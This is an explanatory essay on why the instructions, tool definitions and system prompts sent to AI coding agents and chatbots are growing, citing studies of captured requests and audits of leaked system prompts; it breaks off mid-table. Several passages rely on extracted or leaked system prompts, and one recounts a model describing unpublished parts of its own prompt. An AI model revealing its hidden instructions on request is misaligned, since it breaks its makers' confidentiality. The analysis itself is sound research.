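# Why prompts for AI agents are growing longer and more specific, and what that means for delegation

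## What a prompt for an AI agent contains, and why it might grow or shrink

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, using tools such as a file editor or a command line to carry out a task. Its prompt is all the text the model receives before it produces its next output. The user writes some of that text, often a small part. The company that makes the agent writes standing instructions, other developers write the tool descriptions, and the user's team may keep files of guidance that the agent reads whenever it starts.

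Most of the layers of this text that researchers have tracked grew through 2025 and 2026, though some shrank. Many people had expected the text to shrink as models improved, because they thought a better assistant would need less explaining. Whether prompts grow or shrink matters for delegation, which means giving an agent a task and the right to make some of the decisions in it. An added sentence can take a decision away from the agent or supply a fact the agent needs to decide well, and a word count does not separate the two. Most of the evidence concerns coding agents, which write and change software.

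### The agent and its harness

A language model only produces text, so it needs other software to open files or run programs. Engineers call this software the harness. It assembles the model's input, runs the tools and returns the results to the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness joins the user's message to its own instructions and sends everything to the model. The model replies with either a final message or a request to use a tool, for instance to list the files in a folder. If the reply is a tool request, the harness runs the tool, adds the output to the end of the text and sends the whole text back. This repeats until the model produces a final message. One message from a user can set off hundreds of tool calls.

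Models read text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word, and a model's context window is the most text it can take in at once. Anthropic says that several of the models that run in Claude Code, its coding agent, now have a window of a million tokens. Prompts therefore rarely have to be short to fit, but there is still a reason to keep them short, since Anthropic warns Claude Code users that a model makes more mistakes, and may lose track of earlier instructions, as the window fills.

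### The layers of text

| Layer | Who writes it | When the model receives it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The agent's maker | In every request |
| Tool definitions | The maker, the model's provider, outside developers | In every request, or on demand |
| Project instruction file | The user's team, sometimes from the agent's draft | From the start of each session |
| Skill | The maker, the team or outside authors | A short description first, the rest when a task calls for it |
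| Task specification | The user, or the agent after questioning the user | When work on the task begins |
| User message | The user | When the user sends it |
| Conversation history | The user, the model and the tools together | In every request after the first |

The system prompt holds the maker's standing instructions on how the model should behave, use its tools and format its answers. Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, a walkthrough of one illustrative session, shows that Claude Code users never see the system prompt. Codex users can substitute their own file, but by default the harness sends instructions that OpenAI wrote for the model in use.

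A tool definition gives a tool's name, a plain-language description and the format of the arguments it accepts. Outside developers supply definitions for their own tools, such as the weather forecast in Bolin's example, through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to other services. A description can also include advice on when to use the tool. Anthropic reports in *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) that it used to repeat such advice in the system prompt and now keeps it in the tool descriptions. Text can therefore move between layers, so a shorter system prompt does not necessarily mean that the model receives less instruction. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Paixão, Tavares and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "instruction stack" for everything that the harness adds to the user's words, both instruction text and tool definitions.

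Project instruction files, such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md, contain the information a team wants the agent to have in every session, including the commands that build the program, the preferred code style, and the rules for submitting a change. A skill is a packaged set of instructions for occasional work. A task specification describes what one piece of work must achieve, the limits it must stay within, and how someone will check it. For larger features, Anthropic advises users to start with a minimal request, let the agent interview them, and have it write the specification from their answers.

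In the walkthrough, the user types a 45-token request to fix a fault in a sign-in service. The harness has already loaded about 7,850 tokens, including 4,200 of system prompt, 1,800 of project instructions and 450 of skill descriptions. Anthropic chose these representative figures for teaching. The agent then reads four source files, which add 6,900 tokens to the conversation history.

Codex resends the whole history at every step, so the total amount of text it sends grows with the square of the number of steps. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the hundredth request carries 100,000 tokens of history, and the harness has by then sent about five million in total. When a new request begins with exactly the same text as the previous one, the provider can reuse its earlier computation, and Bolin explains that the work of running the model then grows only in proportion to the length of the conversation.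 Near the limit of the context window, the harness replaces the history with a summary. All of this happens within a single session, whatever the instructions are. The dispute is over growth from one month or release to the next.

Each message in a prompt has a role, such as system, developer, user or assistant, but the role doesn't reliably show who wrote the message. Codex, for example, puts its own description of the working folder into a message with the user role. An agent can also write a request when it hands part of its task to a subagent, a separate model session. In Anthropic's walkthrough, the agent's request is 120 tokens long, three times the length of the human message that led to it.

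### Length and specificity

Suppose that a company's customers have trouble logging in and an employee turns to an agent. The request could be one line: "Fix the login bug." It could be a paragraph:

> Since Tuesday's release, customers who reset their password cannot log in for about ten minutes. Make new passwords work immediately. Do not change the login page. Add a test that fails without your fix.

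A page-long prompt might add that two login systems run side by side because hospital customers have a contract for the old one until March, and that the billing software reads from the same temporary store of passwords. It might also forbid writing passwords to the logs and list the steps in order: reproduce the fault, write the test, change the code, run every test, and ask before touching the database.

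The page is both longer and more specific than the line, but a prompt can have one of these properties without the other. A request is specific to the extent that it settles choices the agent would otherwise make. A page that urges the agent to be thorough, think hard, follow best practice and write clean code settles almost none of them. The instruction "In session.py, change the password cache lifetime from 600 seconds to 0" settles nearly all of them in one line, but whoever writes it must already have found the fault, which is most of the job.

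Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes two mistakes engineers make when writing prompts. Some write brittle if-then logic to force exact behaviour, while others write vague guidance and assume that the model shares their background. Anthropic recommends the smallest set of information that fully outlines the expected behaviour, and adds that "minimal does not necessarily mean short".

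Detail also takes time to write, sometimes more than it saves. In *Prompt around and find out*, a newsletter about AI and work, Snyder reported using short prompts for summaries and brainstorming, where any interesting answer would do, and much longer ones for finished products. The first prompt for an 18-slide deck was well over 1,000 words, and revisions brought the total past 3,000. After three hours, Snyder was happy with three slides and made the other 15 by hand in half an hour.

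### Facts, goals and procedure

The sentences on the invented page are of three kinds: facts, goals and limits, and procedure. The hospital contract and the shared password store are facts that the model cannot get from the request. "Make a new password work at once" is a goal, and the ban on passwords in the logs is a limit. The ordered list of steps is procedure.

A better model won't necessarily reduce the need for all three equally. Skilled workers need procedure least. The need for facts depends more on access than on skill. An agent that can read the code may discover the shared store, but it will not discover a contract that exists only in the sales office. Goals and limits fall somewhere between. A model can guess that passwords should stay out of a log, because hardly anyone wants them there, but leaving the login page alone is a particular user's choice. The categories also overlap.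 For example, "Ask before touching the database" describes a step, but its purpose is to keep one decision with the user.

Others have divided the text differently. UW PLSE's *Being a Long Prompter*, a post from the programming languages and software engineering group at the University of Washington, distinguishes core requirements, background information and implementation details. It argues that background helps with requirements the writer has not yet thought of, because an agent that knows why someone wants something is more likely to choose well where the request gives no instruction. Paixão and colleagues divide the text that harnesses add into directives, information, and text that only marks the structure of the conversation. Directives cover what the model must, may or should not do. They include goals, limits and procedure together and are subdivided by subject, such as tool use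 or communication, so a rise in directives would not show whether makers were stating more aims or prescribing more steps.

### The case for shorter prompts, and the reply

The case for shorter prompts is that a capable assistant infers what a person means. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* says that older prompts often spelled out the process because earlier models needed help to stay on track, but that with a stronger model the same steps can add noise, narrow the search for a solution and produce mechanical answers. OpenAI recommends describing the desired result and letting the model choose how to reach it. Anthropic's engineers had similarly observed, in writing about context engineering, that smarter models need less prescriptive instructions.

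Both companies are talking mainly about procedure. OpenAI's suggested outline for a complex prompt still includes the goal, success criteria, constraints, output format and stopping conditions. Its later advice in *Using GPT-6.2* keeps the same division. Developers should specify the outcome, say which decisions need the user, and describe their code's conventions, while the model should make reasonable, reversible assumptions about the rest and report them.

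The reply to the case for shorter prompts is that even a highly intelligent model can't infer a preference it has no evidence of. Anthropic tells Claude Code users, "Claude can infer intent, but it can't read your mind." Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* compares the model to a brilliant new employee who doesn't know the firm's norms. It suggests showing the prompt to a colleague who knows little about the task, and expecting the model to be confused wherever the colleague is.

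UW PLSE's post adds a thought experiment. If the software that agents produce gets longer while the prompt stays the same length, the agent must be supplying the extra details. Reviewers of new models, for instance, ask for an application that shows live satellite positions and then mark it down for a plain design, though they never asked for an attractive one. The post argues that anyone who sends corrections afterward did care about the missing details and gave an incomplete request, in reply to the possible defense that people leave out of short prompts what they do not care about.

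That rejoinder is only partly right. People often learn what they want only when they see a first attempt, as the post acknowledges, and a longer opening message could not have captured a preference they did not yet have. In such cases, a quick draft may work better than a long prompt, or the agent can ask. But facts and choices still have to reach the model somehow, whether from the user, a file or an earlier session. If the user stops typing them because the harness supplies them, the user's message gets shorter but the model's input does not.

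### Six explanations of growth

Six explanations could account for longer prompts. They can hold together, and in different layers.

Agents have more tools than they used to, and their prompts include a definition of each one. If added tools explain the growth, most of the new text should be in tool definitions, and prompts should grow in jumps when makers add tools. Steady growth in the prompt of an agent whose tools stayed the same would be evidence against this explanation.

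Makers also add protections and policies on matters such as permissions, dangerous requests or copyright, which could explain why prompts grow. New passages on these subjects would support this explanation, especially if they appeared soon after an incident or dispute. The explanation would be much weaker if such passages remained a small and constant part of a growing prompt.

Some of the text in a prompt may make up for a model's weak judgement. Anthropic says this was true of its early rules for Claude Code, which guarded against worst cases such as deleted files but were wrong for some requests. If this explanation is right, developers should be able to delete such rules without loss when a stronger model arrives, and weaker models should need longer prompts. If the same rules helped models of every ability equally, that would count against the explanation. Prompts may also need to change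 because a new model behaves differently. OpenAI suggests that developers moving to GPT-6.2 Astra reconsider the instruction to be concise, since the model already is. It also offers paragraphs to add because the model may stop and wait for confirmation when a user's intent is unclear.

Prompts may grow simply because rules accumulate. An agent makes a mistake, someone adds a line to prevent a repeat, and nobody removes it later. Anthropic recommends adding instructions after tests expose a failure, but its advice for CLAUDE.md files also recommends asking whether the agent would make mistakes without a given line, and removing the line if not. Edit histories can show which of these recommendations people follow. Many additions, few deletions and contradictory rules left in place would support this explanation, while regular large cuts would be evidence against it.

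Software can now assemble context with little human effort. Agents draft instruction files, keep notes for later sessions and fetch documents, and caching lowers the cost of repeatedly sending a long, unchanging opening. If this is why prompts are growing, the layers that software fills should get longer while people type about as much as before. Longer messages from people would point to another cause, except that dictation has made those easier to produce too. UW PLSE's post describes dictating prompts because typing is too slow for the amount of detail.

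The last explanation is that people give better models larger tasks, which leave more to decide. If so, requests should get longer as jobs get larger, and most of the added text should be facts, goals and limits. If requests for small, familiar jobs grew just as much, task size would not be the reason. This explanation implies that stronger models will get longer prompts, whereas the explanation based on weak judgement implies shorter ones. Both effects could occur at once, with procedure disappearing from prompts while descriptions of the work grow.

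## What five coding agents send to their models

To test whether added tools explain the growth of prompts, researchers need everything a harness sends, including the tool definitions that users rarely see. Paixão and colleagues collected that text for five coding agents: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI, Alibaba's Qwen Code and Anomaly's OpenCode. Between each agent's first release and August 2026, the opening request grew in all but OpenCode, where it shrank. Tool definitions supplied most of the new text in Claude Code and Qwen Code, but less than half in Codex, whose request grew the most.

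### Capturing the first request

Paixão and colleagues intercepted a real request from each of the 1,911 stable versions of the five agents published before 25 August 2026. Source code alone would not have shown what the model receives, because a harness assembles its request while it runs, from several files and facts about the computer. Anthropic also does not publish Claude Code's source. The researchers installed each version in a fresh container, an isolated and disposable Linux system, with an empty working folder. A script redirected the agent's traffic from the model's provider to a server on the same machine, then submitted the same 21-character sentence every time. Some agents first send a request to a helper model to name the session, and the server answered those with a stock title. It kept the first request meant for the main model.

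This worked for 1,886 releases. Fifteen of the 25 failures were OpenCode versions that could not set up a model provider under these conditions.

The researchers captured only the first request, so differences between two captures come from the release rather than from how a conversation went. But the captures leave out anything a harness loads later. The researchers also used an empty folder with no project instruction file and a new user account with no outside services connected, so a working developer's request would often be longer.

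| Agent | First release | Releases captured | Latest request compared with the first | Tool definitions, median release | Tool definitions, latest release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | April 2025 | 174 | 7.8 times as long | 12.1% | 40.5% |
| Qwen Code | July 2025 | 120 | 4.5 times as long | 52.5% | 72.3% |
| Claude Code | February 2025 | 493 | 2.3 times as long | 79.6% | 77.4% |
| Gemini CLI | June 2025 | 192 | 1.4 times as long | 35.0% | 18.9% |
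| OpenCode | June 2025 | 907 | Almost a quarter shorter | 60.9% | 63.2% |

The percentages are shares of the request's characters. The latest requests range from 29,387 characters in OpenCode to 124,873 in Qwen Code, about the length of 20,000 words of ordinary English. Each growth factor compares only two releases, so it depends heavily on how long the agent's first request was. Codex's first and last requests come from separate programs, because OpenAI rewrote Codex in another programming language between the two.

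### Inside one Claude Code request

The last Claude Code release in the study, 2.1.243, sent 74,078 characters. The user's sentence made up 0.03% of them. Definitions of 20 tools took up 57,346 characters and the system prompt 9,517. The rest was mostly messages that the harness adds, such as the list of available skills, and formatting.

Claude Code's Workflow tool, which coordinates several agents on one job, accounts for about a quarter of the request. Its description is 19,290 characters long, twice the length of the system prompt. The model is supposed to use this tool only when a user explicitly asks for such coordination, but the harness sent the description even though the test sentence contained no such request.

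Makers also put rules of conduct in tool definitions. For example, in 492 of the 493 Claude Code captures, the instruction to credit Claude as co-author of a code change is in the description of the command-line tool, so someone who read only the system prompt would miss it.

An independent count from a year earlier found similar proportions. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025) compares the text before and after a major release that came with a new, stronger model, Sonnet 4.5. The system prompt shrank only slightly, from 188 lines to 169, as did the tool definitions, from 869 to 851. In both versions, the tool definitions were more than four times as long as the system prompt.

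### How much of the growth comes from tools

In Claude Code, tool definitions grew from 21,005 characters in the first captured release to 57,346 in the last. In Qwen Code, they grew from 9,317 to 90,317. The growth factors imply that tool definitions made up roughly 87% of the text that Claude Code gained and 83% of what Qwen Code gained.

The growth also came in jumps, as one would expect if tools caused it. Qwen Code's release 0.21.2 added 65,282 characters of tool definitions, four-fifths of all the tool text the agent gained over its history. In each of the five agents, between five and ten releases account for half of all the editing that Paixão and colleagues measured. Across the five, only 29% of releases changed an instruction or a tool.

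"More tools" is a slightly misleading name for this, though, because the Workflow description alone equals more than half of the growth in Claude Code's tool text. An agent can gain one tool with long instructions on when to use it, which would hardly change the tool count.

Codex doesn't fit the explanation. Its first request was about 13% as long as its latest, so growth accounts for about 87% of the latest request. Tool definitions make up 40.5% of that request, so they could account for at most 46% of the growth, even if the first release had none. The rest must be mostly instruction text. Gemini CLI probably doesn't fit either, since tool definitions make up a much smaller share of its latest request than of its median one.

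OpenCode also fits the explanation poorly, but for a different reason. Tool definitions make up nearly two-thirds of its request, yet the request became shorter while the agent's lists of capabilities became longer. The study counts these lists, which name the available skills, subagents or tools, as instruction text, and they grew in all five agents. Counting them with the tool definitions would help the explanation a little, but the largest increase was 5,600 characters, which is small compared with the jump in Qwen Code.

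### Loading tools on demand

In March 2026, Claude Code's release 2.1.69 replaced 18 tool definitions with one new tool, ToolSearch. The first request fell from 77,601 characters to 20,380. A day later, release 2.1.70 brought the definitions back, at least in the captures.

Anthropic's documentation page *Tool search tool* describes how this kind of search works. The developer still supplies every tool definition but marks some as deferred. At first the model receives only the search tool and the tools that were not deferred. To find another tool, it sends a search, and Anthropic's servers return up to five matches by default and expand them into full definitions so the model can call them.

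It is not entirely clear why the full definitions came back. Anthropic did not mention the switch in its long release notes for 2.1.69. In the notes for 2.1.70, it reported fixing two faults in tool search. The model had sometimes returned an empty answer right after a search, and customers who reached Claude through another company's server had been getting errors. Claude Code would now detect such servers and turn off the part of tool search they could not handle. Paixão and colleagues had pointed Claude Code at their own server, so the full definitions may have returned only for them and for customers with a similar setup, while everyone else kept the short request.

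The latest capture is open to the same doubt. Anthropic has documented that its development kit disables tool search when requests go to a server that isn't Anthropic's. Another version of that page, Anthropic's *tool search*, gives the opposite default for customers using such a server, so the company apparently changed the default at some point. Until someone captures an ordinary customer's traffic, the 57,346 characters of tool definitions are best read as what Claude Code sent in this setup.

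Whatever the cause, the episode shows that an agent can have tools without describing them to the model in advance. Claude Code's request lost 74% of its text from one release to the next, but the agent could still find the missing tools by searching. If the study had ended that day, it would have shown Claude Code's request shrinking by more than a third since the first release. Some of the missing text would also have reached the model later in the session, which a study of first requests would miss.

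Users who connect many outside services have the most reason to defer tool definitions. Anthropic has seen definitions take up 134,000 tokens before optimization, and says those for the issue-tracking service Jira alone take up about 17,000. In its example with more than 50 outside tools, tool search leaves 191,300 tokens of the context window free, compared with 122,800 without it. Models also pick the wrong tool when several have similar names. The captures don't show any of these effects, so tools may explain more of the growth in prompts for users with many connected services than the five agents' figures suggest.

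Other makers have adopted the idea. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol et al., 2026) examined the source code of eleven harnesses in July 2026, including eight it had also examined in April. In April, only Claude Code held back tool definitions in this way. By July, Codex did so by default for tools that users connect through MCP. Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, also made its model search for the definitions of outside tools if they would fill more than 10% of the context window. Qwen announced in June that Qwen Code's new tools for operating a computer's screen would load on demand, but the release that added 65,282 characters of definitions came later.

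### Text added, text removed, and the reasons given

The instruction text, meaning everything in the stack apart from tool definitions, changed far more than it grew. Paixão and colleagues split it into sentence-length segments and compared each release with the one before. Across all five agents, the makers added 306,176 characters in new segments and removed 263,685, for a net gain of 42,491, about a seventh of what they added. Tool definitions in Claude Code and Qwen Code alone grew by nearly three times that amount.

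For every 100 characters added to the makers' prompts, about 86 were removed, which counts against the idea that these prompts grow because nobody ever deletes a rule. Some of the removed text was reworded rather than abandoned, because the comparison treats a heavily reworded sentence as one removal and one addition. But rewording also takes somebody's attention, which is missing when rules merely pile up. Anthropic, for instance, changed Claude Code's policy on comments in code five times. The strictest version, which forbade comments unless the user asked for them, lasted from release 0.2.49 to 1.0.128.

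The researchers studied the four agents with public source code to learn why developers made these changes. They used a language model to trace each change to the commits (recorded code edits) that made it. They grouped the commits into 496 sets, most of them pull requests (bundles of edits submitted for review), and used the same model to find stated motives in the discussion attached to each set. Two people checked a sample of the traced links and found 795 of 798 correct.

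Developers gave a reason in 444 of the 496 cases. Of those, 34% cited the model's behaviour, 29% a new capability and 23% maintenance, and a single change could have several motives. Changes aimed at behaviour usually came with a direct explanation of the new wording. One Gemini CLI pull request, for example, was meant to stop the agent from editing files when the user had only asked a question. In 114 of the 127 changes made for a new capability, developers explained the feature but said nothing about the prompt text that came with it.

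These percentages count changes regardless of size. A one-line correction counts as much as a release that adds 65,000 characters, so behaviour could be the most common motive while new capabilities produce most of the growth. The percentages include deletions and exclude Claude Code.

Safety came up in only 13 cases, about 3%. Even when developers gave a reason for changing the passages on permissions and hard-to-undo operations, they mentioned the model's behaviour in 13 of 24 cases and safety in two. These counts probably understate the role of safety, because a developer who stops an agent from deleting files may describe the work as fixing bad behaviour. Still, such passages make up only 2% to 6% of instruction text in the median release. They did not shrink in any agent, but the 3,400 characters that Qwen Code gained are less than 4% of its total growth. Barbaste and colleagues also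 found that none of the eleven prompts they studied tells the model to refuse harmful requests. The makers leave that to the model's training. Protections and policies therefore explain very little of the growth in coding agents' prompts.

### More tokens without more solved tasks

Longer prompts might be justified if they helped agents solve more problems. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code with the same open model, Qwen3-Next-80B. They ran the model on their own server so that nobody could update it during the experiment. Each release made two attempts at each of 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports in which a fix counts as correct if it passes the project's tests.

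The share of solved tasks fluctuated around an average of 30.5%, with no statistically significant trend. The best result, 39%, came from one of the earliest releases. Average token use per task rose 71%, from about 391,000 in the first nine releases to about 668,000 in the latest.

Very little of that increase came from a longer opening prompt. The first request, including tool definitions, grew by about 8% between the earliest and latest releases, while the number of exchanges between harness and model rose by 18%. The extra exchanges matter more because the harness resends the history each time. By a rough calculation, 18% more exchanges would raise the number of tokens used to resend the opening prompt by about 27%, including the prompt's own growth, and the number used to resend the history by about 39%. Both figures are well below 71%, so something else must have contributed, perhaps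 longer output from tools or a few very long runs. Changes to the tools may explain the jump in release 0.1.5, whose developers rewrote the search tools and changed how tool results reach the model. Its token use was 52% higher than that of the previous day's release, while the share of solved tasks stayed at exactly 26%.

All this development may still have achieved something, since a test with 50 tasks could easily miss a small improvement. Ben Sghaier and colleagues also found that releases with a larger share of feature work tended to solve somewhat more tasks (a rank correlation of 0.44), although those releases also used more tokens. The experiment stops at version 0.10.3, well before the release that added 65,282 characters of tool definitions, so it does not show what that addition did for Qwen Code's users.

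Comparisons between whole harnesses suggest something similar. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) reports results for several harnesses running the same models. On its larger set of tasks, in eight of twelve comparisons between two harnesses on the same model, the two scored within five percentage points of each other. Averaged over models, Claude Code scored within two points of mini-SWE-agent, a research program with a core of about 100 lines of code and a single tool, the command line.

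A maker could fairly reply that fixing bugs in a test environment is a poor measure of what the additional text is for. Barbaste and colleagues point out that much of a production harness is for preventing destructive actions, recovering from errors and letting users add their own tools, none of which raises a benchmark score. If that is right, a good part of the stack serves the people who supervise the agent and the companies that sell it, and that part would still be needed with a more capable model.

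### Rules that leave the prompt

A maker can also control an agent without prompt text. If the harness blocks a command, the prompt doesn't need to forbid it. Barbaste and colleagues concluded from the changes they saw between April and July 2026 that rules of behaviour were moving from prompt text into configuration, meaning settings that the software enforces.

A maker can replace a written ban with a block in the software or simply delete it. Both changes shorten the prompt by the same amount, but only deleting the ban delegates the decision to the agent.

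The main example in the comparison is closer to a deletion than a move into configuration. In April, every prompt in the sample that mentioned Git, the standard system for recording versions of code, told the agent not to commit changes unless the user asked. Claude Code, OpenCode and Hermes still had this rule in July. The French company Mistral had replaced it in its agent, Mistral Vibe, with instructions on how to commit. OpenAI had dropped it from Codex's newest prompts. Barbaste and colleagues at first present OpenAI's change as a move into configuration, because Codex had a setting related to commits. They then note that the setting covered only how commits credit the agent and was no longer in use by July, so no setting had replaced the rule. Still, no maker gave its agent permission to publish changes to a shared server on its own.

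OpenAI also removed Codex's instruction not to fix unrelated bugs. Barbaste and colleagues think that makers drop such rules as models learn the norms behind them. They inferred this from the source code and did not run a model with and without the rules. Some of the code supports a link between a prompt's rules and the model's ability, or at least its habits. Hermes sends certain passages to models from OpenAI, Google and several other companies but never to Claude, and its developers' comments cite failures they observed in particular models.

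Written rules can also describe enforcement that doesn't exist. According to the editing tool description that OpenCode sends to its model, an edit will fail unless the model has read the file first. Barbaste and colleagues looked for this check in the code and found none.

Codex's growth figure is also harder to interpret because Codex keeps separate instructions for each generation of models. After release 0.19.0, Paixão and colleagues ran Codex with GPT-5, but the prompts that no longer contain these rules are for later models, up to the GPT-5.6 family. The 7.8-fold growth may therefore describe a prompt that Codex does not send to its newest models.

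## System prompts in deployed products

Passages on permissions and hard-to-undo operations make up only a few percent of the instruction text in coding agents. But those agents mostly serve programmers. A chatbot open to the public has more to guard against, such as questions about drugs, users in distress and requests for song lyrics, so protections and policies should be most likely to lengthen prompts in public chatbots.

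### More protections in longer prompts

*AISPA* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) audited the system prompts of 88 commercial products, taken from six public repositories of leaked or disclosed prompts. The sample has 37 general chatbots, 25 coding assistants and 26 other products, such as search tools and autonomous agents. The audit marks each instruction that protects users or works against them, under eight headings that include truthfulness, privacy, the safety of actions and the handling of unsafe requests. A language model proposed the labels, six trained annotators screened them, and three experts settled the final list. An instruction that fits several headings is counted once under each.

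The average prompt grew from about 9,000 characters in 2024 to over 30,000 in 2025, and the average number of protective entries rose from 15.0 to 38.4. Lin and colleagues conclude that developers pay more attention to safeguards as products mature.

These averages compare different products in the two years, because the audit has one prompt per product, counts each generation of a chatbot separately, and places each prompt in the period of its release. Anthropic's prompts average 62.3 protective entries, while some companies' average fewer than five, so a few more Anthropic prompts in the later group would raise the average even if nobody had edited a prompt.

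It is fairer to compare successive models from the same company. In the system prompts that leaked, protective entries rose from 26 to 81 between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6, from 25 to 83 between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 Thinking, and from 5 to 21 between Grok-1 and Grok-4.2.

Protections probably account for only a small part of the growth in prompt length. The text grew faster than the number of protections in it. The 2024 averages work out at about 1.7 protective entries per 1,000 characters, and the 2025 averages at no more than 1.3. The audit found 2,420 entries in 1,818 passages, most of them single sentences, so the 23 extra entries amount to roughly 18 extra sentences. At 200 characters each, those sentences would add about 3,500 characters, a sixth of what the average prompt gained. The audit does not cover most of the rest, because Lin and colleagues left out instructions that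 only define what a product does, such as "Use the add_memory tool to store user preferences".

"Protective" is also a broad label. It covers refusing harmful requests as well as "Do what has been asked; nothing more, nothing less", which Lin and colleagues count as respect for the user's control. In 34 of the 88 products, at least one instruction works against users. One that recurs in coding assistants and autonomous agents is an order to carry out planned actions without asking first. Such an order delegates more to the agent, but the maker has made that choice for the user.

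### What most of the words are about

The audit left out most of the text. In *Configuration, Not Conscience*, Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026) merged four public collections into 407 prompts from 62 companies. They split the prompts into paragraphs and used a program to assign each paragraph to the subject whose vocabulary it matched best. Tools and protocol (what the tools do and how to call them) made up 58.0% of the words, formatting and style 12.4%, memory and context 7.4%, and safety policy 5.4%.

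The program is crude and labelled only 35 of 48 paragraphs correctly in a check. It was right about four of the six it had labelled as tool text and four of the six it had labelled as safety. Errors on that scale could change either share considerably, but they are unlikely to close a gap of more than ten to one. Makers also use emphatic words more often when writing about tools. Of 4,725 lines containing words such as "NEVER" or "CRITICAL", 639 concern tool use and 56 concern harmful content. Another 478 concern editing files and keeping code safe, some of which Lin's audit would count as protective.

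The two studies seem to disagree largely because they measure different things. Suppose a paragraph explains how to use a memory tool and ends by forbidding the model to store private information. Lin's audit would record a privacy protection, while Patsakis's program would probably classify the whole paragraph as tool instructions. A prompt can therefore contain many protections and still consist mostly of tool instructions.

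Conclusions about Anthropic's system prompts depend heavily on whether one reads the published or the leaked versions. The company publishes dated prompts for its Claude apps, and Patsakis and colleagues could match five of them with leaked copies for the same models.

| Average of five Claude models | Published prompt | Leaked copy |
|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 3,080 | 20,215 |
| Share on safety policy | 34.5% | 8.9% |
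| Share on tools and protocol | 17.1% | 57.2% |

Multiplying these averages gives about 1,060 words on safety in the published prompt and 1,800 in the leaked copy, compared with about 530 and 11,600 words on tools. The leaked copies therefore contain more safety text than the published ones, but it sits among far more text about tools.

Anthropic leaves the tool instructions out of the system prompts it publishes. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) found this by asking Claude Fable 5.1, which described detailed rules for a tool that ends abusive conversations. The published prompt never mentions that tool. The model said such rules come in separate blocks, depending on which features are on. A model's account of its own prompt can be wrong, but this one fits the leaked copies.

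On this evidence, Patsakis and colleagues are right that a system prompt is closer to a configuration file than to a statement of values. But their breakdown by subject covers prompts collected in the summer of 2026, so it shows what long prompts contain but not which part grew. Identifying that part would require comparing successive versions of the same prompt.

### Why leaked versions are weak evidence of growth

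Anthropic's published prompts changed by modest amounts. Across 12 dated versions for its Sonnet models, the company added or removed an average of 1,319 words per version, for an average net change of 362 words. Across nine versions for the larger Opus models, it added or removed an average of 1,424 words, for an average net change of 585. The net figures probably include decreases as well as increases, since eight increases of 585 words would total more than the length of any of the five published prompts in the comparison.

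In one collection of leaked Claude prompts, the text changed by an average of 15,049 words per version, more than ten times the average for the published prompts. Between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, the leaked copy grew by 6,987 words, while the published prompt grew by 859.

The second extracted copy may be longer because Anthropic wrote thousands of words of new tool instructions that it didn't publish, or because the person who extracted it obtained more of the prompt or had more features switched on. Lin and colleagues found two public copies of the Opus 4.6 prompt, one of 102,000 characters and the other of 237,000. The longer one includes the full tool definitions. If someone compared the shorter copy with a later prompt extracted as completely as the longer one, the prompt would appear to have more than doubled, even if Anthropic had not added a word.

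Part of the tenfold difference also comes from length, because the leaked copies are 6.6 times as long and so have more text to change. Relative to length, the leaked series changed by about 74% per version and the published Sonnet series by about 43%, which is a less than twofold difference.

The published series omits tool text, which accounted for most of the growth in two of the five coding agents. It therefore shows how Anthropic's rules of conduct changed, but not how much text Claude receives in total. Lin's averages also rely on leaked prompts, so some of their growth could come from people extracting prompts more completely over time.

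### Additions and cuts in one new Claude prompt

Comparing two versions sentence by sentence avoids some of these problems, because the wording often shows why a passage is there. Willison compared the published prompts for Claude Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. The newer prompt has a long section that forbids reproducing song lyrics, poems, or passages from books, even when the user supplies the lines one at a time and calls the song their own. Anthropic added it within days of the news that Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell were suing the company for training on databases of lyrics. Willison doubts this was a coincidence, and the timing is consistent with the idea that disputes make prompts grow.

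The new rules also forbid drawing known characters and logos, and include a worked example in which a parent asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog. Willison suggests that Anthropic may not have worried about such drawings until the model became good enough at drawing with code. If so, a new ability created the need for a new policy, and classifying every addition as either "capability" or "protection" would miss that connection.

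*What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (Breunig, 2026) compares leaked copies of the two prompts, which include sections that Anthropic does not publish. Anthropic added a rule against telling people that self-harm helps them. It also expanded its definition of sensitive financial details, which now covers invoices for a person's own work but exempts rent, bills and savings goals. Breunig guesses that users had run into the old definition often enough to justify a rewrite.

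Other additions correct a model's habits or supply missing facts rather than protect anyone. One is an instruction to avoid the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward", which Breunig calls a "hot fix" for a habit that Anthropic had not trained out. The prompt for another model, Claude Opus 5, which Willison (2026) quoted in August, states that Anthropic suspended access to two models in June because of US export controls and restored it on 1 July. These events happened after the model's training data ended.

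Anthropic also made cuts. The old prompt had over 100 words on how many searches to run: one for a single fact, three to five for a medium task and five to ten for deeper research. The new one has 17 words, which tell the model to use as many tool calls as it needs and no more. Breunig suspects that the newer model had followed the numbers too literally. Removing this procedure gives the model more discretion, unlike the expanded privacy definition, which reduces it.

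System prompts can also lose protections. Fable 5.1's prompt no longer includes the instruction that Claude should avoid encouraging people to rely on it or keep talking to it. Breunig could think of two possible reasons for the removal, an innocent one (the rule made conversations end abruptly) and a commercial one (it reduced use).

These examples support the "protections and policies" explanation for growth in the part of the prompt that governs conduct, where lawsuits, sensitive topics and privacy all led to new text. But that part is much shorter than the tool instructions, so even a large increase in protections would lengthen the whole prompt only moderately.

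### Agents that companies build for their own use

Few businesses write prompts anywhere near as long as Claude's. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams in 2025. For agents in production or in a pilot with real users, 33 respondents gave the length of the system prompt:

| Length of system prompt | Share of agents | Number of agents |
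|---|---|---|
| Under 500 tokens | 51.5% | 17 |
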